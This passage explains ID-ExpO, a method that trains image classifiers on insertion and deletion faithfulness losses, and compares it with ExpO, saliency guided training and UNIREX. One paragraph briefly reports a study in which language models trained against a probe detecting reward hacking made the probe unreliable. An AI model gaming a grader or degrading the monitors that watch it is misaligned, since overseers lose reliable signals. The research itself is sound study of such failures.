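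Yoshikawa and Iwata take logarithms for numerical stability, but this also changes what the losses reward. For insertion, the change is mostly harmless. The average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average, so a low insertion loss guarantees a high insertion score on the soft-masked inputs. For example, a loss of 0.2 means a score of at least 0.82.

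For deletion, the same inequality works in the wrong direction, so a low loss does not guarantee a good score. Suppose p is 0.9 and there are two deletion steps, both with a reading of 0.5. The deletion score is 0.50 and the loss is −0.59. If training changes the readings to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss improves to −0.75 but the score worsens to 0.55. The loss can improve in this way because one very low reading can lower it by more than a high reading elsewhere on the curve raises it.

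### The full objective

ID-ExpO fine-tunes the classifier to minimise the following sum over the training samples:

cross-entropy + λ1 × insertion loss + λ2 × deletion loss + λ3 × (sum of the squared attributions)

The developer chooses the three weights λ1, λ2 and λ3. In the image experiments, Yoshikawa and Iwata set λ1 and λ2 to the same value (0.1, 0.01 or 0.001) and λ3 to 0.001 or 0. They picked the values that did best on separate validation data.

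The last term penalizes large attributions. The other terms reward a clear separation between important and unimportant features, and Yoshikawa and Iwata were concerned that the attributions would grow without limit and disrupt training. The temperature rule already removes part of the incentive for growth, because doubling every attribution halves T and leaves the mask values unchanged. The incentive remains if the software treats T as a constant when it computes the gradient, because wider gaps between attributions then appear to give sharper masks.

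The objective is easier to understand when written entirely in terms of cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy is minus a log-probability, the insertion loss is simply the average cross-entropy on inputs that keep only the top features. The logarithm of p / d(s) is log p minus log d(s), so the deletion loss equals the cross-entropy on the whole input minus the average cross-entropy on inputs without the top features. Collecting the terms gives

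(1 + λ2) × cross-entropy on the whole input
+ λ1 × average cross-entropy on inputs that keep the top features
− λ2 × average cross-entropy on inputs that lack the top features
+ λ3 × (sum of the squared attributions)

The classifier learns to name the object from the whole picture and from the highest-ranked parts, and to fail when those parts are missing. For the four-feature classifier, with the soft readings at s = 1, λ1 = λ2 = 0.1 and λ3 = 0.001, the original form of the objective is 0.105 + 0.079 − 0.050 + 0.001, or about 0.136. Ordinary cross-entropy is the biggest term in this example, even at the largest weights.

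The first three terms are ordinary classification losses on different versions of the same picture, except that the third has a minus sign. The minus sign penalises the classifier for using evidence outside the top features, even when that evidence is good. The network in the earlier example gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 if it finds either the animal or the source tag. If the map ranks the animal first, the insertion input at the first step already gets 0.9, so training can barely lower the insertion term. The deletion input also gets 0.9, because the tag is still visible, so the simplest way to lower the loss is to make the network ignore the tag. If the map ranked the tag first, the same loss would push the network to ignore the animal.

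The third term also doesn't specify what the classifier should predict instead. On a ten-class problem, a classifier that gives "horse" a probability of 0.01 after deletion gets the same loss whether it spreads the other 0.99 evenly over the remaining nine classes or confidently predicts "car".

### A deletion loss with no lower bound

Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, but it rises without limit as the probability of the correct class approaches zero, so a loss that subtracts it can fall without limit. Suppose the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the full input and 0.5 after deletion. The deletion loss is −log(0.9 / 0.5), or about −0.59. If the probability after deletion drops to 0.01, the loss falls to about −4.50, and at one in a million it is about −13.71. The drop from 0.01 to one in a million improves the deletion score by less than 0.01, but it lowers the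 loss by more than twice as much as the drop from 0.5 to 0.01.

The other terms do not give the objective a lower bound, because the classifier could in principle keep its confidence on full inputs while driving the probability on deleted inputs towards zero. Training can also make the other terms worse if the deletion term improves by more. With λ2 at 0.1, cutting the probability after deletion from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the objective by 0.39. If the insertion loss and the penalty stayed the same, that would offset a fall in confidence on the full input from 0.9 to about 0.63.

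Research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data, has found that using an unbounded loss of this kind alone can make a model useless. The simplest unlearning method maximises cross-entropy on the data to be forgotten. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a "catastrophic collapse" in language models trained this way, in which their usefulness quickly dropped to zero and they produced gibberish. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients of a simple network can grow without bound under the same procedure.

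*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) traces the problem to the gradient. The loss pushes down the raw score of the correct class with a strength of 1 minus that class's probability, so the push is close to its maximum when the probability is already near zero. The paper also finds that training can stabilize if a second loss preserves performance on other data.

ID-ExpO has several such restraints, which may explain why it trains successfully. It includes cross-entropy on full inputs, gives the deletion loss a weight of at most 0.1 in the image experiments, uses small learning rates, and applies weight decay, which continually shrinks the network's weights. Yoshikawa and Iwata also stop training early if a validation score stops improving. That score combines accuracy with the insertion and deletion scores, so it barely improves when a probability falls from 0.01 to one in a million. These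 measures limit the deletion loss's effect on training, but the loss itself is still unbounded.

### Three versions of the deletion loss

Yoshikawa and Iwata tried three formulas, which they call Del-A, Del-B and Del-C. For a single step with probability d after deletion, they are

Del-A = −log(p / d)

Del-B = log d

Del-C = −log(1 − d)

Del-A is the version in ID-ExpO. Del-B leaves out the term for the full input. Del-C treats the deleted input as an example from outside the class, and its loss cannot fall below zero. The table compares the three losses at p = 0.9. The "push" is how strongly each loss pushes down the correct class's raw score on the deleted input.

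| Probability after deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del-A | 0.00 | −0.59 | −4.50 |
| Del-B | −0.11 | −0.69 | −4.61 |
| Del-C | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Push from Del-A or Del-B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Push from Del-C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In theory, Del-C looks like the better choice. Its gradient is largest when the classifier remains confident without the top features and vanishes as that confidence disappears. A low Del-C loss also guarantees a low deletion score on the soft-masked inputs, which the other two versions do not. In unlearning, *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) similarly replaces the maximisation of cross-entropy with a loss that has a lower bound of zero, to prevent exploding gradients.

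Yoshikawa and Iwata compared the three versions on six small tabular datasets, with LIME as the explainer, and found that Del-A gave the best balance of accuracy, insertion and deletion, possibly because the first deletion steps remove so little that a good classifier should still recognise most inputs. Del-C pushes hard against those correct predictions, while Del-A hardly pushes at all. The comparison did not cover images or the other explainers, where Del-C might do better.

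The choice between Del-A and Del-B matters little. Del-A differs only in adding λ2 times the ordinary cross-entropy, which the objective already contains. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ2 gives the Del-B objective with slightly smaller weights, and this doesn't change which classifier minimises it. For example, Del-A with λ1 and λ2 at 0.1 is equivalent to Del-B with both at about 0.091, apart from a small difference in the effective learning rate. Any large gap between the two in an experiment would more likely come from chance or from the few weights tried than from the difference in formula.

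Schinagl and colleagues instead train their explainer on the average probabilities without the logarithm, subtracting the soft insertion score from the soft deletion score. When both weights are 1, this loss always lies between −1 and 1, and it improves exactly when the difference between the two soft scores improves. Its push on a deleted input is d × (1 − d), which is only 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.01. The loss therefore avoids Del-A's unbounded reward, but like Del-A it gives little push when the classifier is still confident after deletion.

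## Sending the training signal through the explainer

With a soft mask, the optimiser can compute how the loss would change if the attributions changed. The explainer computes the attributions from the classifier, so training can change them only by changing the classifier's weights. The optimiser therefore also has to compute how each weight affects each attribution. It does this by differentiating through the explainer, which means applying the chain rule to every operation between the weights and the attributions. This is fairly simple for LIME and KernelSHAP, because both use only the classifier's outputs. Grad-CAM also uses the classifier's gradients, which complicates the calculation.

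### LIME and KernelSHAP

For LIME, Yoshikawa and Iwata divide each image into 64 patches, or superpixels, which measure 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 by 12 on STL-10, a similar collection of 96 by 96 photographs. For each training image, LIME draws 200 random masks of 64 ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a patch and 0 replaces it. It then fits its weighted regression to the classifier's probabilities for the correct class on the 200 masked copies. A formula called the kernel sets each mask's weight according to how much of the picture the mask keeps. Every pixel gets the regression coefficient of its patch.

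The regression has an exact solution:

φ = (ZᵀKZ + εI)⁻¹ ZᵀK f

Z is the table of masks, with 200 rows and 64 columns, K holds the 200 kernel weights on its diagonal, and f is the list of 200 probabilities. The term εI, with ε = 0.01, penalises large coefficients and ensures that the inverse exists. (The printed formula omits the second transpose, without which the dimensions don't match.)

The classifier affects this formula only through f. The terms in front of f depend on the masks and the kernel, so for a given set of masks, each attribution is a weighted sum of the 200 probabilities with fixed weights. Its derivative with respect to any one probability is that probability's weight.

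Take a picture with two patches and three equally weighted masks, which keep both patches, only the first, or only the second. With ε = 0, the first patch's attribution is

(p(both) + 2 × p(first alone) − p(second alone)) / 3

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the attributions are 0.7 for the first patch and 0.2 for the second. Raising p(first alone) by 0.03 raises the first attribution by 0.02 and lowers the second by 0.01. Training to widen the gap between the attributions therefore makes the classifier more confident when given only the first patch and less confident when given only the second.

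LIME and KernelSHAP differ in the kernel. LIME gives the most weight to masks that keep nearly the whole picture. Yoshikawa and Iwata use a kernel based on L2 (straight-line) distance for images, although the 2023 version of the paper by Yoshikawa and Iwata describes a cosine kernel. KernelSHAP weights a mask that keeps k of D features by

(D − 1) / [C(D, k) × k × (D − k)]

where C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from D. This favours masks that keep either very few features or almost all of them. For the blank input and the full input, the formula divides by zero. Their weight is therefore infinite, and the regression has to match the classifier's output exactly on those two. The choice of kernel matters when features interact: *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that it significantly changes how the regression divides non-linear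 effects among the features.

KernelSHAP gives tiny weights to masks that keep about half the features. For example, one tabular dataset in the ID-ExpO experiments, the steel plate faults dataset, has 28 features. A mask that keeps one feature has a weight of about 0.036, while a mask that keeps 14 has a weight of about 3 billionths. If each feature has an even chance of being kept, most masks keep between 9 and 19 features and so have weights below 25 billionths. Yoshikawa and Iwata report that such small values made the calculation unstable, and they suspect that this reduced the classifier's accuracy on some datasets.

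Judging from the formula, this could happen in two ways. Some of the weights are many times larger than others, so a few masks can dominate the regression and provide too little information to determine 28 coefficients. The inverse then contains very large numbers, which amplify both small changes in the probabilities and the gradients during training. The ε term limits this, but it can also be too strong. The weights of 200 such masks typically add up to only a few millionths, far less than 0.01, so unless the software rescales them, the penalty outweighs the data and the coefficients no longer estimate Shapley values. Drawing masks in proportion to the kernel and then weighting them equally would avoid most of this.

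### Grad-CAM and second derivatives

Grad-CAM needs no masked copies. It takes a stack of grids from one of the network's inner layers, which are 8 by 8 cells for CIFAR-10 and 6 by 6 for STL-10 in ID-ExpO. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the grids, and f is the probability of the class, then

ωᵢ = the average, over the cells of Aᵢ, of the derivative of f with respect to that cell

map = max(0, ω₁A₁ + ω₂A₂ + …)

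Because the channel weight ωᵢ is already a derivative, finding out how it depends on the network's weights means differentiating a second time.

Suppose the output is v × w × A, where A is a single cell and v and w are weights in two later layers. The channel weight is then v × w. If v is 2 and w is 0.5, the channel weight is 1, and raising w by 0.1 raises the channel weight by 0.2, a rate of 2. This rate is a second derivative of the output, taken once with respect to A and once with respect to w. It isn't zero even though the output is linear in A.

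The standard way to compute such derivatives is double backpropagation. The software runs a backward pass to get the channel weights, records every operation in that pass, and later runs a second backward pass through the record. This avoids building the full table of second derivatives, which would be far too large for a modern network.

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in the network's weights can switch a unit on and make a channel weight jump. Etmann (2019) showed in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that a loss containing gradients of a ReLU network has such jumps, but argued that training on batches of images makes them much less of a problem. Etmann studied gradients with respect to the network's input, but the argument also applies to Grad-CAM if the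 inner layer is treated as the input to the rest of the network.

Grad-CAM's final step sets negative values to zero, which also blocks part of the training signal. If a cell's sum is negative, a small change leaves its value at zero, so the optimiser gets no gradient through that cell. A region that the map misses entirely can therefore appear in it only as a side effect of other changes.

It is easy to lose the gradient through an attribution map by accident. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) describes training on the attributions of B-cos networks, an architecture designed to explain its own outputs. The original code "detached" part of the calculation, treating those values as constants during the backward pass. This did not change the maps, but training on them required a new version of the code.

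### Two routes from the loss to the weights

The weights affect a reading both through the map and through the classifier's response to the masked input. Let θ be the weights, φ the attributions and m the soft mask. For insertion, the masked input is z = m × x + (1 − m) × b, where x is the original image and b the replacement. The chain rule splits the derivative of the reading r = f(z) into two parts:

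dr/dθ = (∂f/∂θ with z held fixed) + (∂f/∂z × ∂z/∂m × ∂m/∂φ × ∂φ/∂θ)

We call the part before the plus sign the response route because it changes the classifier's response to a fixed masked input. The rest is the map route, which changes the attributions and therefore which features the mask keeps.

One factor in the map route is ∂z/∂m, which equals x − b for a single pixel, so a pixel that already equals its replacement value contributes nothing. Another is ∂m/∂φ, which equals T × m × (1 − m) if the threshold and the temperature T stay fixed. This factor is close to zero for features that the mask keeps or removes almost completely, so the map route depends mainly on features near the cut-off.

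The earlier classifier with output 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.1c + 0.1d illustrates both routes. Suppose the explainer returns the four coefficients as attributions. At the first insertion step, the soft mask is 0.66, 0.34, 0.21 and 0.21, and the reading is about 0.474. Raising the coefficient of a from 0.40 to 0.41 with the mask held fixed raises the reading by about 0.0066. Updating the mask to match the new attributions adds about 0.0009. The response route therefore has more than seven times the effect of the mask update, although the ratio could be very different in a real network.

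Only the gradient from the map route accounts for changes in the explanation. The gradient from the response route treats the map as fixed, but updating the weights can still change the map, because the same weights produce both the map and the output. In this example, a's attribution would rise to 0.41 even if the training signal came entirely from the response route.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021) observed such a side effect in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. Their method masks the features with the smallest input gradients and trains the classifier to give similar outputs with and without them. It chooses those features by sorting, which passes on no useful gradient, so in effect only the response route operates. The maps still changed, as most input gradients moved close to zero and a few stood out clearly.

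The two routes are especially hard to separate with LIME and KernelSHAP, which compute their maps entirely from the classifier's responses to masked images. Training can change the map only by changing those responses, and a classifier could in principle do this without changing its outputs on unmasked images.

An earlier paper, *Tell Me Where to Look* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018), used a sigmoid mask to remove the region highlighted by a Grad-CAM-style map, and trained the network to give the class a low score on what was left. The aim was to make the map grow until it covered the whole object, and the maps did become more useful for outlining objects. But the network can also lower this loss without changing the mask, by ceasing to recognise the parts of the object outside the highlighted region. The paper attributed its results to the map without checking whether this had happened.

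### Blocking the gradient through the map

An ablation, which removes one component of a method, could measure how much each route contributes. Researchers would fine-tune one classifier with ID-ExpO as usual and another with the map detached. The detached version would still compute a new map at every step and mask the image with it, but no gradient would flow back through the map. Both versions would need the same starting weights and the same search over λ1, λ2 and λ3. A third version could isolate the map route by classifying the masked inputs with a frozen copy of the current weights.

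If the detached version scored as well as full ID-ExpO on the original hard-mask tests, the improvement would come from training the classifier on inputs masked according to its own maps, and differentiating through the explainer would be unnecessary. If it scored much worse, the gradient through the maps would be contributing an important part of the improvement.

Neither result would show whether the explanations had become more faithful. The response route can make a map more accurate. For example, if the map for a horse classifier already ranks the animal first, training can teach the classifier to ignore the source tag. The map route can improve a score without making the map more accurate if it changes a LIME map only by changing how the classifier reacts to masked images.

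Yoshikawa and Iwata do not report this ablation, which would block the gradient through the map. They compare ID-ExpO with ordinary fine-tuning, two versions of ExpO and an adversarially robust network (one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its inputs), and they test three deletion losses. No other published study appears to have run the ablation for insertion and deletion losses. Some methods use only one route. The hard cut-off of Chan and colleagues limits their faithfulness losses to the response route, while Møller and colleagues freeze the classifier, so only the map can change. These methods also differ in their explainers and tasks, so comparing their results wouldn't show what each route contributes to ID-ExpO.

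The closest comparison is *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models with a penalty based on a probe, a small detector for an unwanted concept in a network's internal activity. Here too the gradient has two parts. One changes which outputs the model produces, and the other changes the score that the probe assigns to a given output. Detaching the score removes the second part. In experiments on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded, the original probe remained largely reliable after training with the score detached. Training with the score attached made the probe much less reliable, even when that training reduced the hacking.

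This suggests that sending gradients through a measuring tool can damage it, which is a reason to run the ablation on ID-ExpO. But the comparison is loose, because ID-ExpO is partly meant to change the map, whereas the probe was supposed to keep working as before. Fel and colleagues also point out that the probe's readings can still change when the score is detached, because the network underneath keeps changing. The same would be true of a detached attribution map.

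Without further training, researchers could also run the tests on the fine-tuned classifier using the original classifier's maps. If the old maps scored nearly as well as the new ones, most of the improvement would have come from changes in the classifier's responses rather than in the maps.

### Computational cost

Yoshikawa and Iwata give the forward computation for one weight update as O(B(E + S)), where B is the number of images in a batch, E is the computation needed to explain one image, and S is the number of masked inputs that the two losses require per image. For LIME and KernelSHAP, E is O(M + D³), where M is the number of masked copies and D is the number of patches. The D³ term comes from solving the regression. With 64 patches, D³ is about 260,000, so this step takes little computation compared with running the classifier 200 times.

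The number of forward passes per image also depends on the step size. For LIME, the paper states that each step adds D pixels, or 64, so covering half of a CIFAR-10 image would take 8 steps per loss. But the paper's reason is that all pixels in a patch have the same attribution, which suggests that each step should add one patch. A patch is 16 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 144 on STL-10, so covering half an image would take 32 steps per loss on either dataset. The Grad-CAM experiments do advance one map cell at a time. The method's public code, *IDExpO* (Yoshikawa and Iwata, 2024), has a usage example only for Grad-CAM, so it does not resolve the step size for LIME.

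The table counts the forward passes per training image when the losses cover half the pixels.

| | Whole image | Explainer's masked copies | Insertion and deletion inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, CIFAR-10, 64 pixels per step | 1 | 200 | 16 | 217 |
| LIME, STL-10, 64 pixels per step | 1 | 200 | 144 | 345 |
| LIME, either dataset, one patch per step | 1 | 200 | 64 | 265 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 64 | 65 |
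| Grad-CAM, STL-10 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 37 |

Ordinary fine-tuning needs one forward pass per image. With batches of 128 images, LIME alone requires 25,600 masked copies per update. At 217 passes per image, one epoch over the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 8.7 million forward passes, and training can last 50 epochs. Grad-CAM needs far fewer forward passes, but it requires more computation than the table shows because it needs the extra backward pass for second derivatives.

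Yoshikawa and Iwata do not report training times, but Ismail and colleagues do for their simpler method, which needs only one masked copy per image. Their method increased the time for one pass through CIFAR-10 from 24 seconds to about 75 and doubled the memory required. ID-ExpO with LIME is likely to be much slower on the same hardware, and Yoshikawa and Iwata suggest dividing the work among several GPUs.

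Using a random sample of the insertion and deletion steps, as Møller and colleagues do, would reduce computation considerably for Grad-CAM but much less for LIME, because most of LIME's passes usually come from the 200 masked copies. Detaching the map would save more for LIME, because the 200 copies would then need no backward pass, which typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. At 217 forward passes per image, detaching it would cut the total computation by about 60%.

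All of this overhead applies only during training. Running the finished classifier, or explaining one of its predictions, takes the same amount of computation as before fine-tuning.

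## Other training losses built on masked or perturbed inputs

ID-ExpO rewards a classifier for keeping the correct answer when given only the top-ranked features, and for no longer giving that answer when those features are removed. Researchers published several related losses between 2019 and 2023, most of which reward only one of these behaviors or neither. A classifier can keep its answer on the top features and still rely on many others, so knowing what each loss rewards helps in interpreting its results.

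### Rewarding a good linear fit

ExpO, the method that ID-ExpO modifies, removes nothing from the input. It adds random noise to the features and measures how well a linear formula describes the model's outputs at the resulting points. Plumb and colleagues define the error of an explanation as

fidelity error = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over points x′ near x

where f is the model and g is the linear explanation at x. Running LIME at every training step could be too slow, so ExpO fits its own linear formula. For each training example, it draws a set of noisy copies, runs the model on them, finds the best-fitting line by least squares, and adds the average squared error of that line to the loss.

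Take a model with one feature and outputs of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at the values −1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting line gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the average squared error is 0.08. If training lowered the middle output to 0.3, the three outputs would lie on a line and the error would be zero. With two copies the error would always be zero, because a line can pass through any two points. For the same reason, ExpO needs more copies as the number of features grows, and the least-squares step then takes a lot of computation. A faster version perturbs one randomly chosen feature at a time.

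Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets, with 20 training runs for each. The table compares normal training with the full version of ExpO on six of them, leaving out the seventh, which is almost exactly linear. The explanations come from LIME, and lower values are better in every column.

| Dataset | Prediction error, normal | Prediction error, ExpO | Fidelity error, normal | Fidelity error, ExpO |
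|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.041 | 0.011 |
| Communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Housing | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Music | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Song release year | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

The results were similar for a classifier that predicts whether a hospital patient will die. Its accuracy was 83.0% with normal training and 83.4% with ExpO, while the fidelity error fell from 0.182 to 0.051. The version of ExpO that needs less computation had a fidelity error of 0.085 and an accuracy of 82.0%. Standard penalties on the size of a network's weights, which might also make the network simpler, had almost no effect on the regression models' explanations.

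The wine data suggest how ExpO achieves this. In five explanations of the normal model, the weight on sulphates ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. In the ExpO model's explanations of the same five wines, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.18, and the weight on alcohol was always 0.30. The ExpO network seems close to a single linear formula, and it predicted wine quality as well as the normal model. On a problem that needs a more complicated model, ExpO would have to reduce accuracy or achieve less.

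ExpO also has a stability version for inputs such as images, where a linear formula over single pixels means little. An explanation is stable if it changes little between nearby inputs:

instability = average squared distance between the maps for x and x′

The loss penalises only changes in the output, using the average of (f(x′) − f(x))², and doesn't compute any maps. It therefore penalises even a perfectly linear model unless the model's output is constant. On MNIST, this loss reduced the instability of input-gradient maps from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Plumb and colleagues also report that the maps looked much better and focused on particular pen strokes.

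The instability figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the gradients. Dividing every gradient by about 93 would produce the same reduction without changing the pattern in any map. A loss that flattens the output is likely to shrink the gradients, so some of the improvement may come from this shrinkage.

### A user study of ExpO

Plumb and colleagues also tested whether people could make better use of the explanations. They recruited 60 paid participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range. Participants changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount and saw a new explanation after every change. An accurate explanation would help them choose the next change.

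Each participant worked with a normal model and an ExpO model side by side, starting from the same house, for five rounds. The interface hid the features' names, so participants couldn't use what they knew about house prices. It also hid the signs of the weights, so that pressing "+" should always raise the price by the amount shown. The researchers randomised which model appeared on which side.

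The researchers excluded six participants who took hundreds of steps in a few rounds, probably because they were clicking at random. The remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal model, a statistically significant difference. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the normal model's and 15 had no preference. When asked which model behaved more as they expected, 26 chose ExpO, 11 chose the normal model and 17 had no preference.

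Some people who preferred the normal model said that they reached the target faster with it. Its explanations were less accurate, so a change could unexpectedly push the price into the target range. One participant who preferred ExpO said that the normal model's predictions "seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed."

Plumb and colleagues conclude that fidelity and stability remain good proxies for usefulness even after training has optimised them directly. The study supports this for fidelity, and few papers on such losses test it with people. But participants succeed at the task when a weight correctly predicts the effect of changing one feature, which is nearly what ExpO trains for. A more linear model may also be easier to steer regardless of the explanation that comes with it. A simple algorithm that relied only on the explanations also needed fewer steps with the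 ExpO model, which rules out human learning effects as the cause but does not rule out the model's greater linearity.

### Keeping the output without the low-gradient features

Saliency guided training, the method of Ismail and colleagues, masks the features with the lowest input gradients at each step and minimises

cross-entropy + λ × KL(output on the full input, output on the masked input)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. It is about 0.37 if a two-class output changes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5. In the image experiments, λ was 1, and the method replaced half of the pixels with random values. In text, it replaced 60% to 80% of the words, each with the preceding high-ranked word.

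The loss rewards a classifier for keeping its output when low-ranked features are masked, but not for lowering it when high-ranked features are masked. For example, a horse classifier might accept either the animal or the source tag as evidence. If the map ranks the animal first, masking the tag leaves the output unchanged and the KL term is zero. The loss therefore doesn't discourage the classifier from using the tag, even if the map shows only the animal.

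Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on all six image and text datasets. Ismail and colleagues then replaced the highest-ranked pixels in MNIST digits with the black background and tracked the fall in accuracy. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, fell from 3,360 to 1,818. Fine-tuning a normally trained network with the same loss achieved about 70% of that improvement, with an area of 2,259.

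On text, the results varied by dataset. For movie reviews, with plain gradients as the explainer, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency, where lower is better, improved from 0.042 to 0.013. A random order scored 0.056 on comprehensiveness and 0.294 on sufficiency. On e-SNLI, comprehensiveness rose from 0.117 to 0.126 and sufficiency improved from 0.420 to 0.387. But a random order scored 0.366 on sufficiency, so the trained classifier's map was still worse than chance at picking words that preserve the prediction. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the random order also had the best sufficiency, though all the figures there were close to zero.

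Ismail and colleagues report one score for a random word order per dataset instead of one for each classifier, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement in sufficiency comes from better maps. A classifier trained on heavily masked text may stay confident on almost any subset of words, which would improve the score of a random order too.

A separate experiment used ten synthetic time-series datasets, each with 50 features measured at 50 time steps. The researchers made a known block of each series informative by adding a constant to it for one class and subtracting the constant for the other. They then checked how well the maps found the block, using precision (how much of what the map highlights is informative) and recall (how much of the informative block it highlights). They subtracted the score of a random ranking on the same classifier, so a negative value means the map did worse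 than random. The table gives the average precision.

| Network | Gradients, normal | Gradients, guided | Integrated gradients, normal | Integrated gradients, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Transformer | −0.054 | −0.062 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

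The temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series, improved in precision with all six explainers. The LSTM, which reads a series one step at a time, stayed below random. Adding input-cell attention, which lets an LSTM look back at earlier inputs, made it much easier to explain, and guided training helped it further. For transformers, precision fell with five of the six explainers and recall fell with four.

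These tests are more informative than the text scores because they don't depend on how the classifier reacts to masked inputs. They still don't measure faithfulness exactly, because every feature in the block carries the same signal. A classifier could reach its near-perfect accuracy using only some of those features, and a faithful map would then have low recall. The transformer results matter more now than in 2021, since most current language models are transformers.

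Each epoch takes about three times as long, so a full training run on CIFAR-10 takes about 2 hours 35 minutes, compared with 47 minutes for normal training. Fine-tuning needed 70 epochs instead of 124.

### Adding a penalty for keeping the answer

UNIREX, the text method of Chan and colleagues, trains for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With CE for the cross-entropy of the correct class and m for a fixed margin, its losses are

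sufficiency loss = max(−m, CE(top words alone) − CE(full text)) + m

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, CE(full text) − CE(text without the top words)) + m

The method averages them over the same five cut-offs as the ERASER benchmark. The comprehensiveness loss for one cut-off is the same as one step of ID-ExpO's deletion loss, except that it has a margin, which gives it a lower bound that ID-ExpO's version lacks. For example, with a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.9 on the full text, the loss reaches zero when the probability without the top words falls to about 0.33, and any further fall leaves the loss at zero.

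In the simplest version, integrated gradients rank the words and only the classifier is trained. Chan and colleagues compared this version with ordinary training and with their re-run of saliency guided training. All three used integrated gradients and the same transformer language model. The table gives averages over three runs on five datasets. SST and Movies are sentiment tasks, and CoS-E contains common-sense questions.

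| Dataset | Comp., normal | Comp., guided | Comp., UNIREX | Suff., normal | Suff., guided | Suff., UNIREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.292 | 0.258 | 0.113 | 0.171 |
| Movies | 0.134 | 0.124 | 0.505 | 0.219 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| CoS-E | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.297 | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.286 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 | 0.214 | 0.505 | 0.222 | 0.033 | −0.071 |
| e-SNLI | 0.308 | 0.288 | 0.330 | 0.414 | 0.361 | 0.383 |

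The re-run partly replicated the results of Ismail and colleagues. Saliency guided training improved sufficiency on all five datasets but comprehensiveness on only two. On movie reviews, where both measures had improved in the original experiment, comprehensiveness fell slightly. This pattern fits the loss, which rewards the model for keeping its prediction when low-saliency features are masked but not for changing it when important features are removed.

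UNIREX improved both scores on every dataset, with the largest gains in comprehensiveness. Its task performance stayed within one point of normal training on SST, CoS-E and e-SNLI, but fell from 95.3 to 93.3 on Movies and from 69.8 to 66.2 on MultiRC, where results varied widely between runs.

On SST, UNIREX's scores depended heavily on the choice of loss. The comparison used the version with a shared text encoder, which also trains on words that people had annotated. The comprehensiveness loss alone gave a comprehensiveness of 0.350 and a sufficiency of 0.310, while the sufficiency loss alone gave 0.166 and 0.152. Using both losses gave the best sufficiency, 0.113 (lower is better), but a lower comprehensiveness, 0.302, than the comprehensiveness loss alone.

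Chan and colleagues also replaced the explainer with random scores while keeping both losses. Comprehensiveness on SST was 0.171, higher than the 0.119 of integrated gradients on a normally trained classifier. Random scores explain nothing about the classifier's predictions. Since the classifier cannot predict which words the test will remove, training probably made it lose confidence when almost any words were missing. Sufficiency was correspondingly worse, at 0.327. Accuracy on full sentences was 94.1%, slightly higher than with normal training, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

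Integrated gradients did much better than random scores under the same losses, scoring 0.292 on comprehensiveness and 0.171 on sufficiency, so the map does contribute. But part of UNIREX's lead over normal training on SST comes from a weak baseline. Chan and colleagues averaged the gradient over only three steps to keep the computation equal across methods. With 50 steps, the normally trained classifier scored 0.265 on comprehensiveness and 0.199 on sufficiency. The extra steps made each explanation take 12 times as long, but they closed 84% of the gap in comprehensiveness and 68% of the gap in sufficiency without retraining. More steps might also have improved the retrained classifier's scores, which the researchers report only for three steps.

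Accuracy fell only slightly on SST but more on other data. On Yelp and Amazon reviews, without further training, the normal SST classifier scored 92.5% and 91.1%. The UNIREX classifier that used integrated gradients scored 83.9% and 77.9%, with a spread of about 13 points between runs. The version with a separate, learned explainer lost less than two points on either dataset, so not every form of UNIREX has this problem. Still, the results suggest that testing only on the original dataset can miss some of the loss in accuracy.

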